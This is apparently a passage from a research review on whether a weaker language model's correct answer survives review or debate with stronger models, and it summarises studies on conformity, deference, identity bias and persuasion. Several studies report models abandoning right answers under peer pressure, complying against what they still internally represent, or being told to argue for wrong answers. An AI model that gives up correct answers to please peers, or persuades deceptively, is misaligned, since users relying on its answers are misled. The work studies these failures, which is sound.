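Opus's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, fixing 26 failed programs and breaking 5 working ones. But the two models together still solved two fewer problems than Opus alone, and cost about twice as much ($0.44 per problem instead of $0.23). GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own work, so a stronger model wasn't needed for much of the improvement. Some fixes didn't require a better algorithm either. In one case, Opus only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

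When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it fixed 3 of the 10 that failed and broke 13 of the 106 that worked. Opus's review of its own programs fixed 3 and broke 3, so its score didn't improve. These counts don't give a survival rate, because Xiang and colleagues didn't separate out the problems that only GPT-5.5 could solve alone. But GPT-5.5's reviews could have fixed at most 10 programs, fewer than the 13 they broke.

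The harmful reviews they inspected don't look like anchoring. In one, GPT-5.5 threw out a working solution based on a sorted list and wrote a different one that failed. The prompt required a full program every time, which may have encouraged rewriting. In Zhang and Shrestha's programming tasks, weaker reviewers also broke about 25% of the right answers that only the author model had, compared with 8% in mathematics. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), the weaker reviewers in two pairs rejected 18.6% and 18.4% of correct programs, while the stronger ones rejected 3.8% and 9.4%.

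A reviewer's accuracy when answering alone is a poor guide to how many right answers it will spoil. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, analyzed reviews among four small closed models on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Haiku-4-5 each got 803 of 1,000 questions right alone. Both then reviewed answers from Haiku-5-5, which had got 786 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 wrong answers and spoiled 66 right ones, for a final score of 813, ten more than it got alone. Haiku-4-5 corrected 98 but spoiled 122, for a final score of 762, below what either it or Haiku-5-5 got alone.

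GPT-5.4-mini's success with Haiku-5-5 was the exception. None of the three other models improved on Haiku-4-5's answers by reviewing them, and the best reviewer of GPT-5.4-mini added only 0.4 points. For GPT-5.4-nano, the best review reached 78.0%, while using a better model's independent answers gave 80.3%. The sample favored questions on which models disagree, so review may matter less on ordinary questions.

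Newer models still struggle to judge finished work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten coding models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject programs, half of which were wrong. They were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. A reviewer that accepts nearly everything will let through a weaker model's mistakes as well as its right answers. One that rejects about half of all correct work may well reject the weaker model's right answer too.

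In the experiments where reviewers rewrote answers, the reviewer had the last word after a single exchange, so the author could never defend a right answer against a bad correction. If the author has the last word instead, a correct warning may not change the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two ways of organizing several copies of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 hard mathematics problems. A dedicated reviewer that could only advise was right in 86% of its warnings, compared with 64% when the copies shared criticism and approved answers as a group. But the dedicated reviewer's correct warnings were much less likely to change the next answer.

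## What happens to it when the models debate as equals?

Unlike a reviewer, a debater can still see its own first answer when it reads the others'. If only the weaker model starts out right, its answer can be lost because the weaker model abandons it or because the stronger models don't adopt it.

Nilayam and colleagues have data on both. Their panels combine two copies of one model (the *receivers*) with one copy of another (the *peer*). All three answer alone, then revise simultaneously over four rounds. The researchers also gave the same questions to panels of three receivers, because models revise their answers even when they debate copies of themselves. On MuSiQue, the source of the earlier multi-fact questions, three copies of Google's Gemma-3-12B improved from 45.7% to 48.1% after one exchange.

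Most of the measurements cover only the first exchange. *Recovery* is the share of the receiver's initially wrong answers that become right, and *corruption* is the share of its initially right answers that become wrong. *Reception* is recovery on only the questions where the peer started right. When the peer is the weaker model, these are the cases where it correctly dissents.

### Do stronger models listen to weaker ones?

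The peer was the weaker model in four experiments. In the table, "net" is the share of all receiver answers that changed from wrong to right when only the peer was right, minus the share that changed from right to wrong when only the receiver was right.

| Stronger receivers, weaker peer | Task | Only peer right | Receiver then becomes right (reception) | Only receiver right | Receiver then becomes wrong | Net (points) |
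|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-7B | MuSiQue | 10.7% | 62.5% | 21.8% | 23.7% | +1.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-7B | Hard mathematics | 7.4% | 14.7% | 16.4% | 5.8% | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B, Llama-8B | School mathematics | 3.1% | 36.9% | 8.6% | 5.7% | +0.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1 | Hard mathematics | 7.2% | 32.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% | +1.6 |

Stronger models correct their wrong answers more often when the weaker model is right. On MuSiQue, Gemma did so 62.5% of the time when Qwen-7B was right, but only 4.9% of the time when Qwen-7B was wrong too. In the three mathematics experiments, the stronger models became right 15–37% of the time when the peer was right and 6–14% when it wasn't. The samples are small, though. In mathematics, the 95% interval for Gemma's rate when Qwen-7B was right runs from 3% to 30%, so Qwen-7B's right answers may have made no difference in that experiment.

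The highest and lowest reception both come from Gemma and Qwen-7B, with a capability gap of about 10 points each time, so the size of the gap can't explain the difference. Perhaps Gemma can recognize a MuSiQue answer once it reads it because the answer is a short fact, while a competition problem requires following a long derivation that conflicts with Gemma's own. Nilayam and colleagues didn't test this.

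### Listening more is not the same as judging better

Harmful revisions cancelled most of what Gemma gained from discussion with Qwen-7B on MuSiQue, leaving a net gain of nine answers out of 600.

The comparison with three Gemmas gives a similar result. Replacing one Gemma with Qwen-7B raised recovery by 9.7 points and corruption by 9.3 points. The remaining Gemmas gained 1.17 points more than when they debated only each other, with an interval from −2.6 to +5.0.

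Gemma changed its answer more readily on MuSiQue than in mathematics, but it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It was about four times as likely to adopt Qwen-7B's right answers on MuSiQue, and also about four times as likely to give up its own right answers when Qwen-7B was wrong. The ratio between the two rates was therefore almost the same, 2.6 on MuSiQue and 2.5 in mathematics.

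A ratio of 2.5 still shows some selectivity. The ratio needed to come out ahead works as it did for survival and breakage, and the receivers exceeded it in all four experiments:

| Stronger receivers, weaker peer | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-7B (MuSiQue) | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-7B (mathematics) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-7B, Llama-8B | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

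These ratios don't show that the receivers were judging the peer's arguments. A model that starts with a wrong answer is probably less confident than one that starts with a right one, so it would change its answer more easily, whatever the argument. The gains were small, partly because the receivers ignored most of the weaker model's right answers in mathematics.

### Does the weaker model keep its own right answer?

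Nilayam and colleagues also ran these mathematics pairs with the roles reversed, using two copies of the weaker model as receivers and the stronger model as the peer.

| Weaker receivers, stronger peer | Receiver becomes right when only the peer is right | Receiver becomes wrong when only the receiver is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 83.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-8B, Qwen-7B | 78.5% | 84.2% |
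| Qwen-7B, Gemma-3-12B | 62.2% | 31.4% |

The weaker models adopted the stronger models' right answers 2 to 4 times as often as the stronger models adopted theirs. They were also 3 to 15 times as likely as the stronger models to drop their own right answers when the other model was wrong.

The last column covers cases where the weaker model was right and the stronger one was wrong. Llama-8B dropped 84.2% of its right answers after one exchange with a wrong Qwen-7B, even though the panel included a second Llama-8B, which would usually have started with the same right answer. It was about as likely to follow Qwen-7B when Qwen-7B was wrong as when it was right. Llama-8B still gained accuracy overall, because Qwen-7B alone was right on 8.0% of questions, while Llama-8B alone was right on only about 3.1%.

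Not all of these losses are due to the stronger model. GPT-4.1 changed 8.8% of its right answers to wrong ones even when it debated only copies of itself, and it probably did so more often on hard questions. For Llama-8B, the figure was 0.7%.

Some weaker models kept their right answers much more often. In debates with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 lost 34% of the right answers that only it had and Qwen-7B lost 31%, but Qwen-72B lost 10% and Llama-70B lost none. The last two figures are each based on about 30 answers, from repeated runs on roughly five problems.

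### What happens to the group's answer

Nilayam and colleagues don't report the group's survival rate, but their results for two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash and one GPT-4.1 give some idea of it.

The share of problems that exactly one member got right fell from 6.9% before the debate to 3.0% after four rounds. Before the debate, at least one member was right on 87.4% of the problems and at least two were right on 80.5%. After four rounds, those shares were 84.1% and 81.1%. The one member who was right could be GPT-4.1 or one of the Gemini copies, since the copies don't always agree.

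The majority's score barely changed, but the group lost many right answers. On 8.3% of the problems, the final majority was wrong although at least one member had started right. On 2.0%, the majority became right although nobody had started right. Without those new answers, the final majority was right on 79.1% of the problems, less than the 80.5% it would have scored by voting at the start. The debate must therefore have overturned right majorities more often than it rescued lone right answers.

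### A formula for the gain from debate

Nilayam and colleagues propose a simple approximation for how much receivers gain from a peer, beyond what they gain from debating copies of themselves:

gain ≈ *κ* × (peer's accuracy − receiver's accuracy) × reception

Here *κ* is a fitted constant close to 1, and the accuracy difference counts as zero if the peer is weaker. Across nine combinations of receiver, peer and mathematics task, the formula explains 99.5% of the variation in gains, compared with 77.6% for the accuracy difference alone.

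The researchers warn that part of this fit is built into the calculation. If the stronger model also gets right nearly every question the weaker one does, the accuracy difference nearly equals the share of questions on which a receiver could learn from a stronger peer. Multiplying that share by the rate at which receivers do learn then gives most of the gain almost by definition. Reception and the gain also come from the same revised answers.

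The advantage over the simpler formula depends heavily on one small experiment, a 100-question debate between a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. Without it, the accuracy difference alone explains 99.3% of the variation. A test on new pairs gives better evidence. Using Qwen-7B's reception from debates with Gemma-3-12B, the formula predicted that Qwen-7B would gain 15.1 points from GPT-OSS-120B, and it gained 16.9. Using its reception from debates with GPT-OSS-120B, the formula predicted a gain of 6.6 points from Gemma-3-12B, and the actual gain was 7.9.

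When the peer is weaker, the formula predicts almost no gain, however high reception is. That matches the four experiments above, but the formula describes only the net result. The gain could be small because the receivers ignored the weaker model or because, as on MuSiQue, they corrected many answers and changed nearly as many from right to wrong.

### Why the results differ from those for review

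When the weaker model was the reviewer, it kept its own right answers only 17% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to Gemma's 62.5%, which is how often a stronger model adopted a weaker model's right answer.

Comparing like with like gives a more consistent picture:

| Correct dissents in which | Review | Debate, after one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker model reads the stronger model's wrong answer and ends up right | 17% | 16%, 69% and 76% in the three pairs above |
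| The stronger model reads the weaker model's right answer and ends up right | 76% | 15–63% |

Models other than Llama-8B stick to their own answers more in debate than in review. This makes it easier for the weaker model to keep a right answer but harder for it to get the stronger model to adopt that answer.

This is probably because each debater can still see its own answer. When Zhang and Shrestha showed reviewers their own earlier answers next to the author's, the reviewers also kept their own far more often. In Nilayam and colleagues' panels, each receiver also sees a second copy of itself, which will usually agree with it.

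The figures also have different denominators. The review rates count final answers and are averaged over 48 pairs, while the debate rates count each receiver separately and cover only a few pairs. The table therefore can't show that one protocol preserves more right answers than the other.

### Who speaks first

In many debates, agents speak in turn, so only the first answers independently. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested how this affects groups of two weak agents and one strong one. They used ten pairs of models and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. The two weak agents were copies of the same model, the debate ran for four rounds, and the group's final answer was the majority's last answer.

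The researchers measured *influence* on questions where the two models gave different answers alone and the group then chose one of those answers. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the group chose that model's answer.

| Speaking order | Strong agent's influence | Weak agents' influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, weak, weak | 79.8% | 20.2% | 68.8% |
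| Weak, weak, strong | 58.8% | 41.2% | 66.4% |

Letting the weak agents speak first doubled their influence and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. But Xu and colleagues don't report influence separately by which side was right, so we can't tell how many of the weak agents' extra wins were for correct answers. On some questions both sides were wrong, so who won didn't affect accuracy.

Accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the weak agents' extra wins came disproportionately on questions where following them did less harm. The questions used to measure influence made up about 45% of the total, so the change in order shifted the outcome on roughly 9% of all questions. The strong models were 21 points more accurate than the weak ones, so if the shifted questions had been a random sample of the disagreements, accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points, nearly twice the actual drop. This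 estimate is rough, since accuracy also depends on debates that ended with a third answer.

Speaking order matters less when the gap between the models is wider. For each extra point of gap, the strong model had 0.9 points more influence when it spoke last, and the advantage of speaking first shrank by about 0.4 points. Order therefore matters most when the models are closely matched, which is also when the weak model is most likely to have something to add.

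Changing how stubborn the agents were had similar effects. When the weak agents spoke first, prompting them to be less agreeable raised their influence by 4.8 points and cut accuracy by 2.4. Making the strong agent less agreeable raised its own influence by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong agent another 3 points of influence, but accuracy then fell by 0.9, so at least some of what the weak agents contributed was useful.

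Speaking first probably helps because later speakers build on what they have read. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which agents answered independently, only the display order of the answers varied, and later answers had more influence. A strong agent that speaks last is in much the same position as a reviewer, because it has read two matching answers before writing its own.

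### Does a bigger model win more arguments?

A model's size is a poor predictor of its influence on other models. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discuss users' false claims about the answers to multiple-choice questions. After the first round, each model saw the others' latest verdicts and could change its own.

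The researchers counted how often a model switched to a position that another model had just held. If the other five models influenced it equally, each would account for 20% of the total. Llama-3B, one of the two smallest models, accounted for 23–27% of the influence on each of the others. Qwen-3B, about the same size, accounted for 14–19%, and Qwen-32B, the largest, for 17–23%.

Llama-3B may not have persuaded any other model, though. There were only two positions, and when a model switched, that could count as influence from every model that already held its new position. A model that often agreed with the user would therefore look influential whenever others gave in to the user too. The user's claims were also always false, so the experiment didn't test whether a small model could defend a true one.

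Telling the models which of their peers tended to agree with users raised the majority's accuracy by up to 10.5 points. Llama-3B's share of the influence fell from 27% to 19% for Qwen-7B but stayed at 27% for Qwen-3B.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion more directly in *Disagreements in Reasoning*. They took questions that a target model had answered correctly and told a second model to argue for a particular wrong option. Weaker targets were persuaded more often, but the persuader's ability made little difference. If the same holds for true claims, a right answer is not much less persuasive when a weaker model argues for it. The weaker model is still more likely to abandon that answer when it hears a good case for a wrong one.

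Reasoning mattered more than the persuader's ability. Showing the target the persuader's full reasoning as well as its argument raised the success rate from 46.3% to 65.8% in one comparison. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the logical coherence of the reasoning, but in their own control, meaningless padding of the same length raised the rate to 62.3%, which suggests that most of the increase came from length. Reasoning taken from a different model lowered the rate to 32.4%, so the content seems to matter when it clashes with the argument.

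Targets that reasoned before answering were harder to mislead. Turning on their thinking mode lowered the persuader's success rate by 7.8 points on average when the targets saw only the persuader's argument, and by 29.7 points when they also saw the persuader's reasoning.

Unlike in an ordinary debate, the target didn't see its own earlier answer and had to reply with a single letter, so it acted more like a reviewer than a debater. The persuader also argued for wrong answers on purpose, even on questions it could have answered correctly.

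Nilayam and colleagues' results suggest that deliberate errors sway a model less than honest ones. When they told Qwen-7B to defend a wrong answer to every MuSiQue question, Gemma dropped only 4.9% of its right answers after one exchange. When Qwen-7B tried to answer correctly but made a mistake, Gemma dropped 23.7%. Honest mistakes are probably more common on hard questions, where Gemma is also less confident. Tests with planted errors may therefore understate how often a model gives up a right answer in a real disagreement. But planted errors had more effect when repeated. After four rounds, the Gemmas were 4.5 points less accurate than if they had debated only each other.

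### Losing a right answer without a stronger opponent

Right answers also get lost when the models in a debate are equally strong. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether a student's answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, run with different amounts of randomness, gave their verdicts and then criticized and revised them for up to five rounds. When the copies disagreed at first, a copy with the right verdict switched to match its peers in 35–40% of cases. The debate scored 87.0%, while one copy working alone scored 87.8%.

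Laddha and colleagues describe the copy that gives in as facing two arguments against its own. A judge that is alone in being right would have lost a vote two to one, so its change of mind doesn't by itself lower the group's score. The group does worse than an initial vote only if it also overturns correct majorities, as Gemini and GPT-4.1 did. The 35–40% figure therefore measures how easily a small judge gives in to a majority, not how often debate overturns an answer that would otherwise have won.

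Newer models may change their answers less often, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates among models that included GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling on 50 questions about political and social issues. The models ended with the option they started with in 92–97% of comparisons, even though many of their replies expressed disagreement. These questions have no right answer, so a model had little reason to concede. If current models keep their answers as often on factual questions, a weaker model will rarely give up a right answer in a debate, but it will also rarely convince a stronger model.

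### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies reports how often a weaker model's correct answer survives. Nilayam and colleagues come closest, but they follow individual receivers through one exchange, and their models are much less capable than today's best models. The other studies either don't separate correct dissent from incorrect dissent or don't compare a stronger model with a weaker one.

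| Study | Who took part | What it measured | Cases where only the weaker model was right | Group's final answer in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilayam and colleagues | Two copies of one model and one of another | Answers that became right or wrong after one exchange | Reported separately | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Two weak agents and a strong one, speaking in turn | Whose initial answer the group chose | Mixed with other disagreements | Not reported |
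| Kasprova and colleagues | Six models and a user who was always wrong | Whose position other models switched to | Mixed with other disagreements | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | A target that was right and a persuader told to be wrong | How often the target adopted the wrong answer | Only imitated, since the persuader's error was planted | No group answer |
| Laddha and colleagues | Three copies of one small judge | How often a right judge gave in | None, since the judges were the same model | Not applicable |
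| Qian | Two or three recent models | Whether models changed their opinions | None, since the questions had no right answer | Not applicable |

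## Why does a model give up a right answer?

Suppose a weaker model answers a question correctly, reads a stronger model's wrong solution and switches to it. There are at least three possible explanations. In *persuasion*, the reasoning in the solution changes how the model works out the problem. In *deference*, the model treats the disagreement itself as evidence that it made a mistake, whatever the reasoning. In *compliance*, the model states the other answer but would still give its own if agreement didn't matter.

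Deference isn't necessarily a fault. When the two models disagree, the stronger one is right more often, so a weaker model that always switched to the stronger model's answer would become more accurate overall, even though it would give up its own answer every time it was the one that was right.

### Switching without hearing an argument

Models often give up right answers without being given a reason to. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw one-line messages from six invented peers, such as "I go with (B)", and then answered again with its first answer still in the conversation.

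The peers either all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were mixed. In the mixed group, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
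| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

When peers all agreed on a wrong answer, harmful revision rose by 47.3 points compared with the mixed group, while agreement on the right answer raised correction by only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

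This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the mixed group already favors the right answer. Going from mixed to all wrong removes all three votes for it, while going to all right adds only three more. The difference between the two unanimous groups is 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%). Qwen2.5-7B followed nearly every unanimous group, right or wrong. The researchers also note that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer alone doesn't help the model solve them.

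Another of their results avoids the problem of question difficulty. When the models had initially got a question wrong, they switched to their peers' unanimous answer 56.8% of the time if that answer was also wrong, and 51.5% of the time if it was right. The models therefore showed no sign of recognizing the right answer when they saw it without an argument. Deference or compliance would produce this result, but persuasion wouldn't.

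Some switches don't depend on the peers' answers. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. The rate ranged from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to about 44% for Llama and Mistral. A study may mistake this instability for social influence unless it also asks the model again without showing it another answer.

When their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models gave up 63.9% of their right answers. Asking them to think step by step cut this to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reconsider after they had seen the peers' answers cut the losses to 41.2%, but it also cut accepted corrections from 52.7% to 33.4%, mostly because the models went back to their first answers. They may have gone back because they had only been complying with their peers, or they may have copied their first answers, which were still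 in the conversation.

### Models give in more on hard questions

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven invented peers gave the same wrong answer, again without reasons, and the researchers counted only questions the model had answered correctly on its own. The models adopted the wrong answer just 13.3% of the time.

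Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were tested in both studies. In Soffer and colleagues' study, each gave in at most 16.9% of the time. In the other study, they gave up 95.5% and 79.6% of their right answers, respectively, when all their peers agreed on a wrong one. The two studies used some of the same kinds of questions, so the format of the conversation probably explains much of the difference. Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation and listed the peers' answers before the model answered. In the other study, the model answered first, then was shown the disagreement and asked to answer again. A model trained to accept users' corrections may treat that as a sign that it was wrong. Neither study tested this explanation, but the difference is so large that we can't apply a rate from one kind of conversation to another.

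Each model gave in most often on the tasks the other 11 models found hardest. The average rank correlation between difficulty and giving in was 0.48, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Larger models solved many more questions, but size alone didn't significantly predict how often a model gave in. The same small model could give in nearly 0% of the time on a task it solved reliably and more than 60% of the time on one it didn't.

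This pattern fits deference, because a model that is unsure of its own answer has more reason to rely on another model's. Some of the right answers on hard tasks were probably lucky guesses, which a model would drop easily for any reason.

Either way, correct dissents are especially at risk, because they occur on questions that a stronger model got wrong. Those questions tend to be hard, and models give in most on hard questions. Reasoning before answering helped in this study too, cutting the rate from 13.3% to 6.7%.

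### Can a model tell which of the two is stronger?

Deference makes more sense if a model has evidence that its partner is usually right. In the master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tried to separate the effect of a partner's ability from the effect of its title. Two models rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then received a description of the other, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett measured deference as the share of trials in which a model moved its rating towards its partner's, with about 500 trials per condition.

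The models were GPT-4.1-nano and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, both far behind current models. Barkett treated GPT-4.1-nano as the stronger one because of its generation and technical specifications, not its accuracy on the reviews.

| Pair | Titles | GPT-4.1-nano moves towards partner | Partner moves towards GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
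| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4.1-nano senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

With equal titles, GPT-3.5-turbo moved towards GPT-4.1-nano 77.9% of the time, while a second GPT-4.1-nano did so 44.1% of the time. Barkett attributes this 34-point difference to ability. Between identical models, a junior title raised deference by only 15 points. When the weaker model had the senior title, both models moved about 75% of the time, so the title didn't reverse the hierarchy.

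The 34-point difference doesn't show that weaker models defer to stronger ones. It compares two different models, and GPT-4.1-nano moved towards GPT-3.5-turbo almost as often (75.7%) as GPT-3.5-turbo moved towards it. The prompts also never named the partner's model, so the only direct information about its ability was a single number.

Disagreement may explain the result better. Two copies of one model will often give the same rating, so neither has a different rating to move towards. Different models will disagree more often, which would raise the measure for both models in a mixed pair, as happened here.

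A senior title halved how often GPT-4.1-nano moved towards GPT-3.5-turbo, from 75.7% to 37.1%. Titles hardly affected GPT-3.5-turbo. In a pilot that listed only credentials, the difference between the two sides was 6 points and not statistically significant. The larger effect appeared once the prompts stated whose judgment should take precedence, so GPT-4.1-nano may have been following instructions.

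*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found that authority had little effect on conformity. Eight models discussed 100 invented policies in groups of 20, and the prompts gave 16 members of each group a private belief against the policy. Support for the policy ranged from a few peers mentioning it casually to an order from the highest authority. The opponents failed to voice opposition 80–88% of the time, and this rate was highest when support was weakest. A test on all 800 runs found some difference between the levels of support (*p* = 0.005), but conformity didn't rise with authority, and six of the eight models showed no significant difference individually.

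This doesn't directly contradict the thesis, because the authority supported a policy rather than another participant's answer, and the policies had no right answer. The prompts also told the opponents to fit in, which may have left little room for authority to increase conformity. When the prompts left out both that instruction and the description of what others seemed to think, conformity was still 52–92%, but YS counted neutral statements as conforming.

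Qu and colleagues found a small effect of authority on questions with right answers. Giving one of the six mixed peers a title such as "team leader" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6%. In another test, increasing the number of titled peers from one to five made models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those peers' answer. But this also increased the number of peers supporting that answer from one to five, because all the titled peers gave it and the others opposed it.

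### Following a peer because it is a peer

In most debates, the prompt tells a model which answer is its own and which comes from someone else. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures how much these labels matter in debates among five copies of one model, where each copy sees one other copy's answer. When the two answers differ, the paper defines *conformity* as the probability that a copy adopts its peer's answer and *obstinacy* as the probability that it keeps its own.

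Their mathematical model treats each answer as having a certain weight in the copy's beliefs. Let *a* be the initial weight on its own answer and *b* the weight on its peer's. Seeing the two answers again adds *u* to its own and *v* to its peer's, and the copy then picks an answer with probability proportional to its total weight. If *S* is the sum of all the weights after this update, then

conformity − obstinacy = [(*b* − *a*) + (*v* − *u*)] / *S*

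The first bracket is the difference in belief, and the second is *identity bias*, the extra weight an answer gets because of whose it is. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a copy starts with a weight of 3 on its own and 2 on its peer's. If it adds 1 to its own and 4 to its peer's, it switches 60% of the time, although it initially favored its own. If it adds 1 to each, it switches about 43% of the time.

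Removing the labels should make *u* and *v* equal, because the copy can no longer tell which answer is its own. The resulting change in conformity minus obstinacy measures identity bias. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Without them, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Labels made models favor the peer's answer more in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, labels made the model keep its own answer more often.

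The peers were copies of the same model, so a peer's answer was on average no more likely to be right than the model's own. Preferring it by four to one was therefore excessive deference, or compliance. This deference also led the model to give up right answers. When the labels were removed for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, wrong peers overturned right answers 64.3% less often, while right peers corrected wrong answers only 14.9% less often.

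Choi and colleagues found broadly similar identity effects in debates between different models. But a weaker model may also favor a stronger one's answer because it finds the content more convincing, so removing the labels that show whose answer is whose wouldn't necessarily make it as likely to keep its own answer as to switch.

A label that carries no information about accuracy can also affect whether a model adopts a wrong answer. Soffer and colleagues told models that they were in "Group Blue" and that their peers were in either the same group or "Group Green". The models adopted the peers' wrong answer 16.4% of the time when the peers were in Group Blue and 4.2% of the time when they were in Group Green. The peers' answers were equally good evidence in both cases, so rational deference can't explain the difference.

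### Compliance, and what a model still represents

A clean test for compliance keeps the information the same and changes only the consequences of disagreeing. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a meeting room should display apples or bananas. The prompt gave each model a preference for one fruit and stated that other members preferred the alternative. Four models switched more often when the ballot carried their name than when it was anonymous. Naming the ballot made little difference to GPT-5.1, but it switched much more often when its vote would also affect a later evaluation.

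The opinions about fruit were the same in each case, so something other than persuasion or deference must have caused the extra switches. But the preference came from the prompt and neither fruit was correct, so the models had little reason to keep it. Bito and colleagues therefore show that models can comply, but not how often they give up a right answer by doing so.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside models that had given in for signs of their original view. They used statements that require two facts, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". A model has to identify Spain, the intermediate fact or *bridge*, before it can answer Madrid. In the main test, neither the model nor its peers mentioned the bridge.

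The researchers used only statements for which a model knew both facts and could combine them. The model first completed the statement alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, taken from another statement with a different bridge. The model completed the statement again with its own first answer still in view. Three of the four models never switched to the peers' answer on a question about capitals, so the Rome example shows the method rather than a typical case. Those models switched only on other kinds of statements, such as which country a person's birth city is in.

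Just before the model began its second answer, the researchers read its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They mainly used the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words the activations at an intermediate layer would make the model more likely to say later. A bridge counted as present if it ranked among the top 100 of the 128,000 to 262,000 entries in the model's vocabulary. The score is the share of cases in which the original bridge was present minus the share for an unrelated control bridge, averaged over layers the researchers had chosen in advance on other questions. A score of 0 means the original bridge appeared no more often than the control.

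| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Bridge score when peers agreed with the right answer | Score after giving in, own answer visible | Score after giving in, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

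Three of the models clearly still represented the original bridge while giving the peers' answer. Gemma's score was 0.82 when it answered alone, 0.61 when it kept its answer despite the peers and 0.24 when it switched to theirs. Qwen3.5-4B's score was higher after switching than when its peers agreed with it, but this reflects which questions it switched on. On the same questions, switching lowered the score in all four models.

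Strengthening the original bridge in the model's activations could also help restore the right answer in the two Qwen models. In runs where the model had given up the right answer, this made that answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8–9% for an unrelated bridge. There was no such effect in Gemma or Llama. The researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results, so these figures may be too high.

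Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. It may work out "Spain" simply because it has read the question. The score was above zero even when they hid or removed the model's first answer, so the model doesn't need that answer to recover the bridge.

This also means that the score can't separate compliance from deference. A model that works out "Spain, so Madrid" and then concludes that it must be wrong because its peers agree with each other would represent Spain too, so a high score shows that the model still worked out the premise, but not that its stated answer was insincere. Nor does a low score show that the model changed its view. In the one case where the models were certainly complying, because a coordinator had told them what to answer, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the others.

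Hiding the model's first answer had a much larger effect on behavior. Replacing it with "(answer submitted)" made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions, up from 8%. The other Qwen model and Gemma also gave in more, while Llama gave in less. This supports the earlier explanation for why most models keep right answers better in debate than in review.

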